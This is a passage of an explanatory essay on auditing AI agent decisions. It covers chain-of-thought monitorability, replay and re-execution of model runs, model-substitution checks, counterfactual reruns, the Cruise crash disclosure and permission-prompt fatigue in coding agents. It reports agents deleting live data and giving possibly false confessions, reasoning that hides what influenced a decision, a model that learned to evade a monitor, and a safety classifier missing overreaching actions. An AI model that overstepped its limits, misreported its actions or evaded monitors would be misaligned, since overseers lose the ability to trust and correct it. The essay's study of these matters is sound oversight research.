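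Part of their argument is that models need written reasoning for hard tasks. A conventional model does a limited amount of calculation before each token. If a problem requires a long series of steps, each depending on the last, the model has to store intermediate results somewhere, and its own text is the obvious place. A model can use a hint on a quiz in one step, but to attack a company's servers it has to keep track of passwords, failed attempts and next moves, which is hard to do without writing down some of the plan. This may be why Wijk and colleagues found so many explicit statements of purpose in the transcripts of the Hugging Face intrusion.

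Tests of monitoring support this. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues describe evaluations they built at OpenAI to measure how much a reader can learn from a model's reasoning. They found that monitors that read the reasoning did better in practical settings than monitors that saw only the actions. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, and the leading models of the time were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. These findings are compatible with the hint experiments. A monitor can be useful if it catches many bad actions, even if the reasoning sometimes leaves something out, but an investigator with a single disputed action needs to know whether that happened in that case.

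Evidence on whether models can deliberately hide their plans has become less reassuring. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over their written reasoning, and that this control declined with further training and longer thinking. By November, it had found that some training can increase control. The two results come from different experiments and may both be right, but the earlier one is no longer a good reason to assume that a current model couldn't leave something out of its written reasoning.

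Training might also help. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for reasoning that helps predict its output, which increases the mutual information between the two. They applied this to three models whose reasoning had become hard to monitor, including one that had learned to evade a monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. Their method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

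This would make a log more useful, but the log still wouldn't prove what caused a decision. A reader can sometimes predict an output from reasoning that didn't produce it. For example, the sentence "I will refund customer 7714" is enough to predict the payment, but it gives no reason for the choice.

### A stated plan and a silent transcript

Written reasoning is good evidence when it states a specific plan before the action and the actions then follow it. Suppose Cursor's transcript had contained this sentence before the request to Railway: "The volume ending in 4f belongs to staging, so deleting it will clear the mismatch." If the next command deleted that volume, the sentence would be strong evidence that the model acted on a mistaken belief that the volume belonged to staging. The matching details would be hard to explain otherwise, and nobody had yet asked for an excuse. The sentence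 would also back up the confession, which has no other support from before the deletion.

If the same transcript had shown the model writing that the volume might hold live data and then sending the request, its confession that it had assumed otherwise would be false. PocketOS would then have much more reason to complain to Anthropic about the model's behaviour, and less reason to complain about how Railway shares volumes between environments. Crane's post contains no reasoning from before the request, so it leaves both possibilities open.

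A transcript that doesn't mention something is much weaker evidence. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that a hint determined a model's answer. Take 25% from Anthropic's experiment as the chance that the reasoning mentions a hint that mattered, and assume that it never mentions one that didn't. If the reasoning turns out to be silent, the chance that the hint mattered is:

P(mattered | silent) = (0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43

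After the model's silence, the investigator's estimate falls only from 50% to 43%. On the same assumptions, a mention would have raised it to 100%. Real cases are less clear-cut because a model can mention a hint that made no difference, but a mention is still stronger evidence than silence as long as models often leave out what influenced them.

So even if the PocketOS agent's reasoning never included the word "production" (the usual term for a live system), the model could still have had a warning. An investigator should also check everything the model received, including file names, command results and Railway's replies, for any sign that the volume held live data. If there was one, the transcript would show that the warning was in the prompt, but not whether it affected the command. To learn that, someone would have to rerun the step with the warning changed or removed.

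## Running a recorded decision again

Software companies use "replay" to mean several things, including rerunning a step with one input changed. Some other kinds of replay don't run a model, so they cannot test what influenced the model.

### Playback, stored answers and re-execution

Replay with stored answers falls between playback and re-execution. The agent's software runs again but gets the model's old answers from a file. The shop might use this kind of replay to investigate why its agent paid customer 7714 instead of 7741.

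| Method | What runs again | What the shop could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | Nothing | The order of the recorded events |
| Replay with stored answers | The harness | Whether the harness turns the model's recorded answer into a payment to 7714 |
| Re-execution | The harness and the model | How often the model chooses 7714 when given the same prompt |

Playback is easy to do reliably on a large scale. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 271,035 public records of people's decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions. The item under review was available in 252,386 of these records, and in all of them playback reproduced content that matched the recorded hash. This confirms that the archive could return the right item. The study did not run anything live again or test whether a rebuilt screen matched what the reviewer had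 seen. Matching hashes also don't show whether the reviewer read the item.

The software company Docker offers replay with stored answers in its agent program, cagent. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) explains that cagent saves each request to the model, with the response, in a file called a cassette. During a replay, cagent matches each new request to a saved one and returns the saved response without contacting the model. A replay takes milliseconds and gives the same result every time.

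Replaying recorded responses is a good way to test a harness. In Han's experiment, the harness clicked in the wrong places because it didn't rescale the model's coordinates. A cassette would have reproduced the misplaced clicks, and an engineer could have checked the repair without calling the model. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a stricter design, which files each response under a hash of the entire request, including the instructions and tool definitions. In strict mode, the system compares the new events with the old ones and reports an error at the first difference. An auditor could use this to check whether an updated harness still builds the same prompt.

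A cassette can't show how the model would respond to a different prompt. Docker suggests recording one session with an expensive model and then trying a hundred versions of the agent's configuration against it. That works if a version changes only the surrounding software, but if it gives the model new instructions, the recorded answer is no longer evidence of what the model would do. Docker advises making a new recording after significant changes to the instructions.

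### Rerunning an ordinary program

An auditor can rerun ordinary software exactly, given a record of everything that reached it from outside. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that does this for someone who relies on a program running on another person's computer and wants to check that the computer's owner has not changed the program.

The program runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one. A monitor logs every incoming message and anything else the program could not have computed, such as the exact point at which a timer interrupted it. The monitor doesn't need to log the program's calculations, because a rerun will repeat them. Each outgoing message carries a signed hash of the log, and Alice keeps these hashes so that she can detect any later rewriting of the log.

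To audit Bob, Alice starts a trusted copy of the program from the same state and feeds it the logged inputs. If the copy's output differs from the messages Bob's machine sent, something other than the agreed program produced those messages. Anyone else can repeat the check without trusting Alice or Bob.

Haeberlen and colleagues tried the system on Counterstrike, an online shooting game in which players often cheat. They examined 26 cheats from internet forums and concluded that an audit would detect all of them, because each required the player to install something in the virtual machine. The system added moderate overhead. The game ran at 137 frames per second instead of 158, and each player's log grew by about 148 MB an hour.

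The audit cannot detect a bug in the agreed program, because the trusted copy has the same bug. Rerunning Horizon this way would have produced the same false shortfalls. The audit would probably have exposed a transaction that a Fujitsu engineer had written directly into the accounts, because that transaction would have been missing from the rerun. The audit also cannot verify inputs from Bob's own keyboard. Haeberlen and colleagues note that a determined cheater could point a camera at the screen and have a robot arm press the keys.

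### Why a language model may answer differently

A language model calculates a score for every possible next token. The software that runs the model normally turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

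In practice, running a model again on the same prompt often doesn't produce the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test with Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The company sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

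The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

A server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. The effect on each token's score is tiny, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text. An answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was, which the customer's own log doesn't record.

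Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that numbers are added in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the fix to SGLang, a program that many companies use to run models. The fix does not guarantee the same result on a different type of chip or a different version of the software, so an auditor would need the same chip type and software version.

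The server may also hold information that is missing from the logged request. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which an agent abandoned one line of work and returned to an earlier point, but the server kept calculations from the abandoned work in memory. Those calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the request no longer contained the abandoned text. An investigator who sent the logged request to a fresh server might get a different decision and not know why.

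Rerunning a decision becomes even harder as time passes. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, warns that "hosted models drift" and treats running a prompt again a month later as a new experiment. Sometimes the model is no longer available, as with the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

The data an agent looks up can change too. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a rerun with live tools tests something different from a rerun with saved tool responses. If the shop has corrected its customer database since the refund, a live rerun would test how the agent handles the corrected records. Saved responses avoid this problem until the agent makes a new search, for which the shop has no saved response.

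### Checking which model produced an answer

Even when an exact rerun is impossible, an auditor may be able to check whether the model named in a log produced the recorded text. The name alone is weak evidence, because companies that run models for others can save money by substituting a smaller or compressed one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models produced outputs that were statistically incompatible with the model Meta had released.

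Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed a check that tolerates rounding differences. It relies on the fact that the "random" choices come from a seed, a number from which anyone can generate the same sequence of random values. In the common method they study, the software calculates the following for each possible token i and picks the token with the largest result:

z_i = s_i + T × g_i

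Here s_i is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature, and g_i is a random value that the seed determines. A verifier with the same seed and a trusted copy of the model runs the recorded text through the copy and calculates z for every token. At each position, the verifier then measures how far the recorded token falls short of the best one:

gap = z(verifier's best token) − z(recorded token)

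Suppose the log contains 7714 and each customer number is one token. If the verifier gets a score of 8.31 for 7741 and 8.30 for 7714, the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If the score for 7714 is 5.10 instead, the gap is 3.21, and a different model or prompt becomes much more likely. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens because one gap is rarely enough to decide.

When the provider was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the check distinguished almost perfectly between the full model and a version compressed to four bits per weight. Subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the researchers allowed for several types of hardware, the standard check could not reliably tell a sampling temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for one of the three models.

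A payment request might contain only a few dozen tokens, so this check is better suited to a provider's work over a whole day than to one disputed payment. If the model wrote out long reasoning before the payment, the verifier would have more tokens to check. The log would also have to contain the exact prompt and the seed, and the verifier would need the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but an outsider would need the developer's cooperation to check a closed one.

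Karvonen and colleagues also describe a faster check, in which the provider saves a compressed sample of the model's internal activity as it runs. This can reveal from two tokens that the model itself was compressed to four bits. But a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and save the resulting activity. The sample would pass the check even though the model had not generated the text.

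Newer methods try to work without the seed. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. It measures how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it, and counts the responses that are far too surprising. The paper notes that nobody can detect this kind of substitution from a single response. The method could therefore give the shop good evidence that its provider sometimes swaps models, but it could not show which model chose customer 7714.

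### Changing one input

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should test that claim by rerunning the agent. The investigator restores the run to a point before the behaviour, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the same agent continue. Reading the finished transcript isn't enough, because the suspected cause may have been present while something else caused the behaviour.

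In one experiment, researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own earlier reasoning and presented it, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory file. The rate at which models openly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. Someone reading one of the original transcripts would see that the model had failed to notice an error, but would have little reason to suspect that the claim's apparent source mattered so much.

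Restored copies of a run can agree with one another and still differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. The five copies restored from each state behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all the copies matched the original. An investigator could easily mistake agreement among reruns for a match with the original, so the reruns have to be compared with the original separately.

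A rerun also needs a control, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) collected 62 failed runs by agents in a simulated online shop. When they restored a run at a random step and repeated the agent's original action, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. If an investigator changes one action and the next run succeeds, the change may not be the reason. Canale and Soulis therefore subtract the success rate after the original action from the success rate after the changed one.

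Sometimes the suspected cause of a decision has also changed something outside the agent's recorded history. Suppose an agent misreads a file name, deletes a folder, and makes a bad decision ten steps later. If an investigator corrects the file name in the history but leaves the folder deleted, the replay would test only whether the text of the misread name affected the later decision. To measure the full effect of the misreading, the investigator would have to restart from a point before the deletion.

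### An instruction and a deletion

In an invented case, an agent deleted a company's data while fixing a login problem. Its prompt included the sentence "Resolve any obstacles yourself without asking." An investigator makes an isolated copy of the system as it was before the deletion and runs the agent 200 times, choosing at random which 100 runs include the sentence. The agent deletes the data in 40 of the 100 runs with the sentence and in 5 of the 100 without it.

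The sentence was necessary for a deletion if the agent would not have deleted the data without it. For a deletion that occurred with the sentence in the prompt, the chance of this is at least:

(0.40 − 0.05) / 0.40 = 0.875

An example with 100 runs shows why. The random choices in each run are fixed in advance, so each run has one result with the sentence and one without it. The agent deletes the data in 40 of the 100 runs when the sentence is present and in 5 when it is absent. At most 5 of the 40 deletions would have happened without the sentence, so it was necessary for at least 35 of the 40, a share of 0.875. It could have been necessary for all 40, if the 5 deletions without the sentence all happened in runs where the sentence would have prevented them.

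This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The investigator assigned the sentence at random, so server load or the time of day did not favour one group.
- The two groups differed only in the sentence. Removing it also makes the prompt shorter, so a careful investigator would try replacing it with a harmless sentence of the same length.
- Every run started from the same state, and no run affected another.
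- The observed rates are close to the true ones. With 100 runs in each group, the true rates could plausibly be as close as 31% and 11%, which would lower the minimum to about 0.65.

Even if all of these hold, 0.875 describes deletions in runs like these. The original deletion happened once, with its own random choices and server load. It may have been one of the 35 or more that would not have happened without the sentence, or one of the few that would have happened anyway, and the investigator can't determine which from the reruns. If the developer has updated the model since the original deletion, the figure describes the updated model.

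If the log included the original seed and the server used a fix like Thinking Machines Lab's, the investigator could reproduce the original run exactly, then run it again with the same seed but without the sentence. This would come closer to showing what would have happened on that day. But after the first word that differs, the same random numbers would apply to different choices, so the result would still depend partly on how the software happens to use them.

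An event can also have more than one necessary cause. Suppose the agent could delete the data only because someone had left a powerful access token in a file, as at PocketOS. If the investigator removed the token but kept the sentence, the agent would delete nothing in 100 runs, and the same formula would give 1. The token's higher figure would not mean that the person who left it was more to blame than the person who wrote the sentence. A court or an employer would still have to decide what each of them should have foreseen.

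### Finding the step to test

Investigators can't test every possible change to a long run, so they need some idea of where to start. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find that starting point by reading the log. Their dataset, Who&When, contains failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together. For each failure, people marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

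The best method for finding the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, but the best method for finding the exact step was right in only 14.2%. The models tested are now old. The task was also hard for the three human experts, who spent a total of more than 84 hours on it and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They judged what a correction would have done without rerunning anything, so the 14.2% measures how often the method agreed with their judgment.

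Later benchmarks have tried to establish the right answer more firmly. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, whose builders planted one error in each of thousands of successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. But planted errors can leave clues, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found some in Who&When Pro. In one group of runs, no written reasoning followed the planted error, so picking the last step with reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time.

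High scores for identifying the decisive step in a failure can mean very little. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always choosing the last step, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the benchmarks they tested. On failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step, this method did about as well as guessing.

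Canale and Soulis test whether a diagnosis works, which avoids the need for labels. They gave 13 recent models the complete log of each failed run and let them replace one action. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than repeating the original action did. The differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably, and there were five runs that no model could repair. These figures can't be compared directly with the 14.2%, because a model gets credit for any change that works, even if it doesn't correct the earliest mistake.

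More than one change can improve an agent's chance of success, so naming a single step as "the cause" of a failure can leave out another. In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and email the customer about it. Seven models rewrote the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five when it sent its original email. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34 instead, and it succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none when it repeated its original action.

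Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif checked 596 failed runs by customer-service agents and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a person when it could still have finished the job. No action in those runs had made success impossible, so an investigator who had to name a decisive step could only pick one by convention, such as the point where the agent gave up.

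## The Cruise crash in San Francisco: a video shown to officials

Officials judging an automated system may see only a short video in an online meeting, while an investigator tracing an agent's failure to one step usually has the whole log and time to study it. Cruise, a driverless-taxi company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), held such meetings with officials in October 2023, after one of its cars ran over a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff played, or tried to play, a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says the footage it saw ended before the dragging began.

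### The crash and the videos of it

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a driverless Cruise car ran over her. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked to a stop, then moved off again almost at once with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph before it stopped again.

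Cruise (2024) later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which had interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the officials. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The report is still very critical of Cruise and quotes many messages that employees wrote at the time.

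Those messages show that Cruise knew about the dragging early. At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, the engineer Matthew Wood told colleagues in a company chat that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 employees had heard about it before the first meeting with officials.

By then Cruise had several versions of the video. Staff had worked overnight with a 14-second clip and cut 4-second and 12-second versions from it. None of the three showed the dragging. They gave the police the 14-second clip and showed reporters a slowed-down, 21-second version. A 45-second video from nine cameras, which Quinn Emanuel calls the Full Video, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't notify anyone until 6:28. The Full Video has no sound, and the dragging is visible in one of its nine panes.

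Cruise's leaders then discussed whether to correct what the company had told the press, and decided not to. Its staff kept showing reporters the 21-second version into the afternoon, along with a statement that the car came to "a complete stop immediately" after the impact.

### Letting the video speak for itself

Cruise chose the Full Video for its meetings with officials. Wood would outline the accident, play the video and answer questions. Employees described this as letting "the video speak for itself".

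Cruise's team expected the second movement to come up. Before the meeting with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, a Cruise lawyer called it the "biggest issue" and said the company would need to explain it. The team prepared an answer but planned to give it only if someone asked.

| Officials | What they saw on 3 October | Discussion of the dragging |
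|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | The Full Video, twice, with connection problems | None |
| NHTSA | Parts of the Full Video, which kept freezing or going blank | None |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol | Disputed | None |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The Full Video, up to half a dozen times, without problems | Yes, after the officials asked |
| California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses taxi services | No video | None |

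In the NHTSA meeting, Wood played the video from a home computer with a poor connection. At least two participants recalled that he once paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Another Cruise lawyer wrote afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it received the complete file. Cruise sent the file at 1:40 p.m. Cruise's staff said NHTSA later told them it had learned of the dragging from that copy.

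The city officials had a clear view, and one asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. Two of the four Cruise employees in that meeting were also seeing the video for the first time. One described the second movement as a "jolt of lightning". The other found the movement very obvious but did not recall seeing the dragging.

### What the DMV saw

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage ended with the car's first stop and that the department learned of the later movement from another agency. CalMatters (2023) reported that the Highway Patrol, whose officers had also attended the meeting, agreed with the DMV, but a Cruise spokesperson said the company had shown "the complete video multiple times".

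Most of Cruise's participants told Quinn Emanuel that Wood had played the Full Video, though some couldn't say whether the officials had been able to see the dragging. One agreed with the DMV. Others recalled officials so shocked by the first collision that they looked away from the screen. Jeff Bleich, Cruise's chief legal officer, who was in the room with the DMV's director, said he had watched the officials' reactions more than the video and left without knowing about the dragging.

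Two later exchanges partly support Cruise's version. On 13 October Cruise showed the DMV a longer video from six cameras, and an official reportedly objected that it was not the nine-camera video they had seen. The objection suggests that the DMV had seen at least the beginning of the Full Video. Three days later, according to a Cruise employee's message, a DMV official accepted that it was the same video but said the department had missed the second movement because Cruise had not gone over the end in detail.

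Cruise's security analysts examined Wood's computer but could not determine which version of the video he had played or whether it had run to the end. They found the Full Video and other versions on the computer, and established that Wood had shared his screen for more than 20 minutes. The media player's history listed only the Full Video, but Wood couldn't remember whether he had used that player or a web browser. Even a complete log from his computer would not have shown what reached the officials' screens over a bad connection.

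Cruise's own files had a similar gap. A contractor had taken more than 100 photos and videos at the scene, some showing a trail of blood behind the car. The company could tell which employees had opened the database that held the images, but not who had looked at them.

Quinn Emanuel concludes that Wood played or tried to play the Full Video and that connection problems probably kept the DMV from seeing the end. This conclusion fits most of the evidence, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Cruise.

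The CPUC and Cruise disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the video. A Cruise employee said that he had offered to play it during a phone call and that the CPUC's analyst had declined. The analyst stated under oath that the employee had made no such offer. Internal messages written before the dispute support the employee's account.

### Why Cruise did not mention the dragging

Early news reports blamed the Cruise car for the accident and left out the Nissan, as did a statement from the fire department. Cruise says its staff were preoccupied with correcting this mistake and expected the video to show the rest. The company sent NHTSA the complete file the same day and answered the city officials' questions about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel considers this hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the dragging, and found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It also heard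 second-hand that people who attended the DMV meeting were relieved afterwards and that one of them said "we dodged a bullet".

Regulators believe a company has to volunteer such a fact, because officials can't ask about something they don't know happened. A Highway Patrol official told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to do so. The DMV said the omission made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. It suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, partly for that reason and partly because of how the car had behaved. Quinn Emanuel agreed with the regulators, calling the debate over which video Cruise had shown "really beside the point" because nobody had told the DMV about the dragging.

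The regulators' case is even stronger for the written reports, because a bad connection cannot explain the omissions. NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise filed its first report at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October, 57 minutes after sending the complete video, and left out the dragging. It also left the dragging out of the follow-up report due after ten days. The paralegal who prepared the first report said he hadn't known about the dragging, and some of Cruise's staff believed the form covered only the collision.

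Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty over these two reports under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024. Two months later it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. That goes further than Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent. But the charge concerned the written record, and prosecutors accepted that employees had tried to show NHTSA the part of the video with the dragging and that it had failed to play. Cruise also paid $112,500 to settle with the CPUC, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

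### What the car's data explained

On 16 October officials asked Cruise why the car had moved forward, whether a remote operator had been connected at the time, and whether the car had made the decision itself. The answers were not in the video. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise had hired, studied the car's internal data and found why it had moved forward. Quinn Emanuel attached Exponent's analysis to the report.

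Just before the impact, the woman was lying in front of the car, and the laser sensors that its collision software relied on could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the impact as a side collision. It would have ordered an emergency stop for a frontal collision, but for a side collision it ordered the car to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car began moving again 1.83 seconds after hitting her.

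In one camera view, her feet and lower legs are visible from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never identified or tracked them, though someone watching this view might conclude that the car had recognised a person and driven on regardless. The car stopped because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

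The data also ruled out poor pedestrian recognition as the cause of the dragging. After the Nissan hit the woman, the software identified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did after the collision, because the software responds to any object other than a vehicle as it would to a pedestrian. An engineer who had only the video might have spent months improving pedestrian recognition without fixing the cause of the dragging.

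Exponent could explain the movement because the car had logged intermediate results that later parts of the software used. The "side collision" label determined the choice of manoeuvre, whereas an AI agent's written reason may have had no effect on its action. Outsiders cannot fully check Exponent's analysis because it relied on information from Cruise and the public version has large redactions.

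Exponent also found that a human driver would probably not have avoided hitting the woman, but that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

### What viewers bring to a video

Viewers can disagree about what a clear video shows. In 2007 the US Supreme Court ruled on a police chase that ended when an officer rammed the fleeing driver's car, leaving the driver paralysed. The majority thought that no reasonable juror could watch the police video and doubt that the driver had endangered the public. It put the video online and said it was happy to let the recording "speak for itself", although one justice had watched it and disagreed.

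For *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), Kahan, Hoffman and Braman showed the video to 1,350 Americans. Most agreed with the Court, but opinions differed sharply between groups. Black viewers, people on low incomes, and those who called themselves liberals or Democrats tended to view the driver more favourably. These viewers had all seen the same chase and disagreed about how dangerous it was, whereas the DMV and Cruise disagreed about whether the officials had seen an event at all. Expectations may have mattered in the Cruise meetings too. Bleich later wrote that both sides had focused on whether the car caused the first contact, and a viewer with that question in mind has little reason to study what happens afterwards.

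Playback speed can also affect a viewer's judgement. In *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016), Caruso, Burns and Converse showed people surveillance footage of a real murder or replays of violent contact in American football. They randomly assigned viewers to normal speed or slow motion. In four experiments with 1,610 people, those who saw slow motion judged the act more intentional, partly because they felt the person had more time to act. The researchers also used the murder viewers' answers to simulate 1,000 juries for each speed. Of these, 39 juries at normal speed and 150 in slow motion started out unanimous for first-degree murder. In four further experiments with 2,737 people, showing both speeds reduced the bias but did not remove it.

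Spitz and colleagues (2018) found something similar among 88 elite football referees who judged 60 fouls. The referees were about as accurate in real time (61%) as in slow motion (63%) when deciding whether to award a free kick or penalty, but they chose harsher punishments in slow motion. This supports the earlier result only indirectly, because the harshness of a punishment does not directly measure perceived intent.

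Cruise slowed its version for reporters to about two-thirds of normal speed, so 14 seconds of footage lasted 21. This may have made the Nissan's driver seem more deliberate, though nobody tested whether it did. Slowing the Full Video would have made the second movement easier to notice, but might also have made a software error look like a choice.

### What a record of a viewing should contain

Cruise could have avoided much of the dispute by keeping a better record of the meetings. The record would have needed to identify the exact file, for example by its hash, and note the playback speed and every pause. It also would have needed a recording of the video as it appeared on the viewers' end of the call. That recording would have shown if the video froze on the DMV's screen, even if it played smoothly on Wood's computer.

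This would still only show what was on the screen. To show that it had told officials about the dragging, Cruise needed a written sentence such as "After stopping, the car moved about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath." A Cruise executive emailed the DMV's director a summary of the accident three hours before the meeting and could easily have included that sentence. An official's reply to it would have been better evidence than any playback log.

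Viewers' questions are also worth recording because they can show what someone noticed. At the meeting with city officials, one official asked whether "this car moves with the woman underneath it", which is strong evidence that the official had understood the video. Cruise's notes from the DMV meeting contain no such question. Cruise staff could have called the department that afternoon to make sure it knew the car had moved with the woman underneath.

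## Approval prompts in coding agents: what a click proves

A click on "Approve" is much weaker evidence of understanding than the question the San Francisco official asked Cruise, because people can click without reading. Coding agents collect many such clicks. Before an agent runs a command or changes a file, its harness may pause and display an approval prompt, a short message that describes the action and lets the user allow or refuse it. If the harness logs the answer, the log connects a named person with the action. How much that proves depends on how often people refuse dangerous requests, what the prompt contained, and whether the agent then did what the person approved.

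### How people answer the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are probably routine and a careful reader would approve them too. But users reject 39% of its plans, and Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many people click through permission prompts by reflex. The comparison is only suggestive, because people may reject a plan when they prefer a different design but have little reason to refuse a harmless command.

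An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate at 93% and described approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Developers reported the same problem to Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that using an agent to save time made little sense if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

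Attention also varies with the request. In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One user's log may therefore mix careful decisions with reflex clicks, and the entries would look the same.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also tested how often people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

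Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop fits approval fatigue, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the test at random. If testers who click quickly got through more prompts, some of the drop would reflect their habits rather than fatigue.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code or data of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. An engineer protecting a company's live database might do much better than 13.6%, but nobody has run the same test on engineers doing their own work.

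Anthropic used the result to justify replacing most of the prompts. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier, a model that labels actions as safe or risky, decides which ones may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had stopped. Anthropic gains from this change because it sells the product, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

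That interest doesn't make the counts wrong, but the choice of commands favoured the classifier, since a program designed to block destructive commands should do well on obvious ones. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might have treated "Clean up the PR", a request about a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the change's history.

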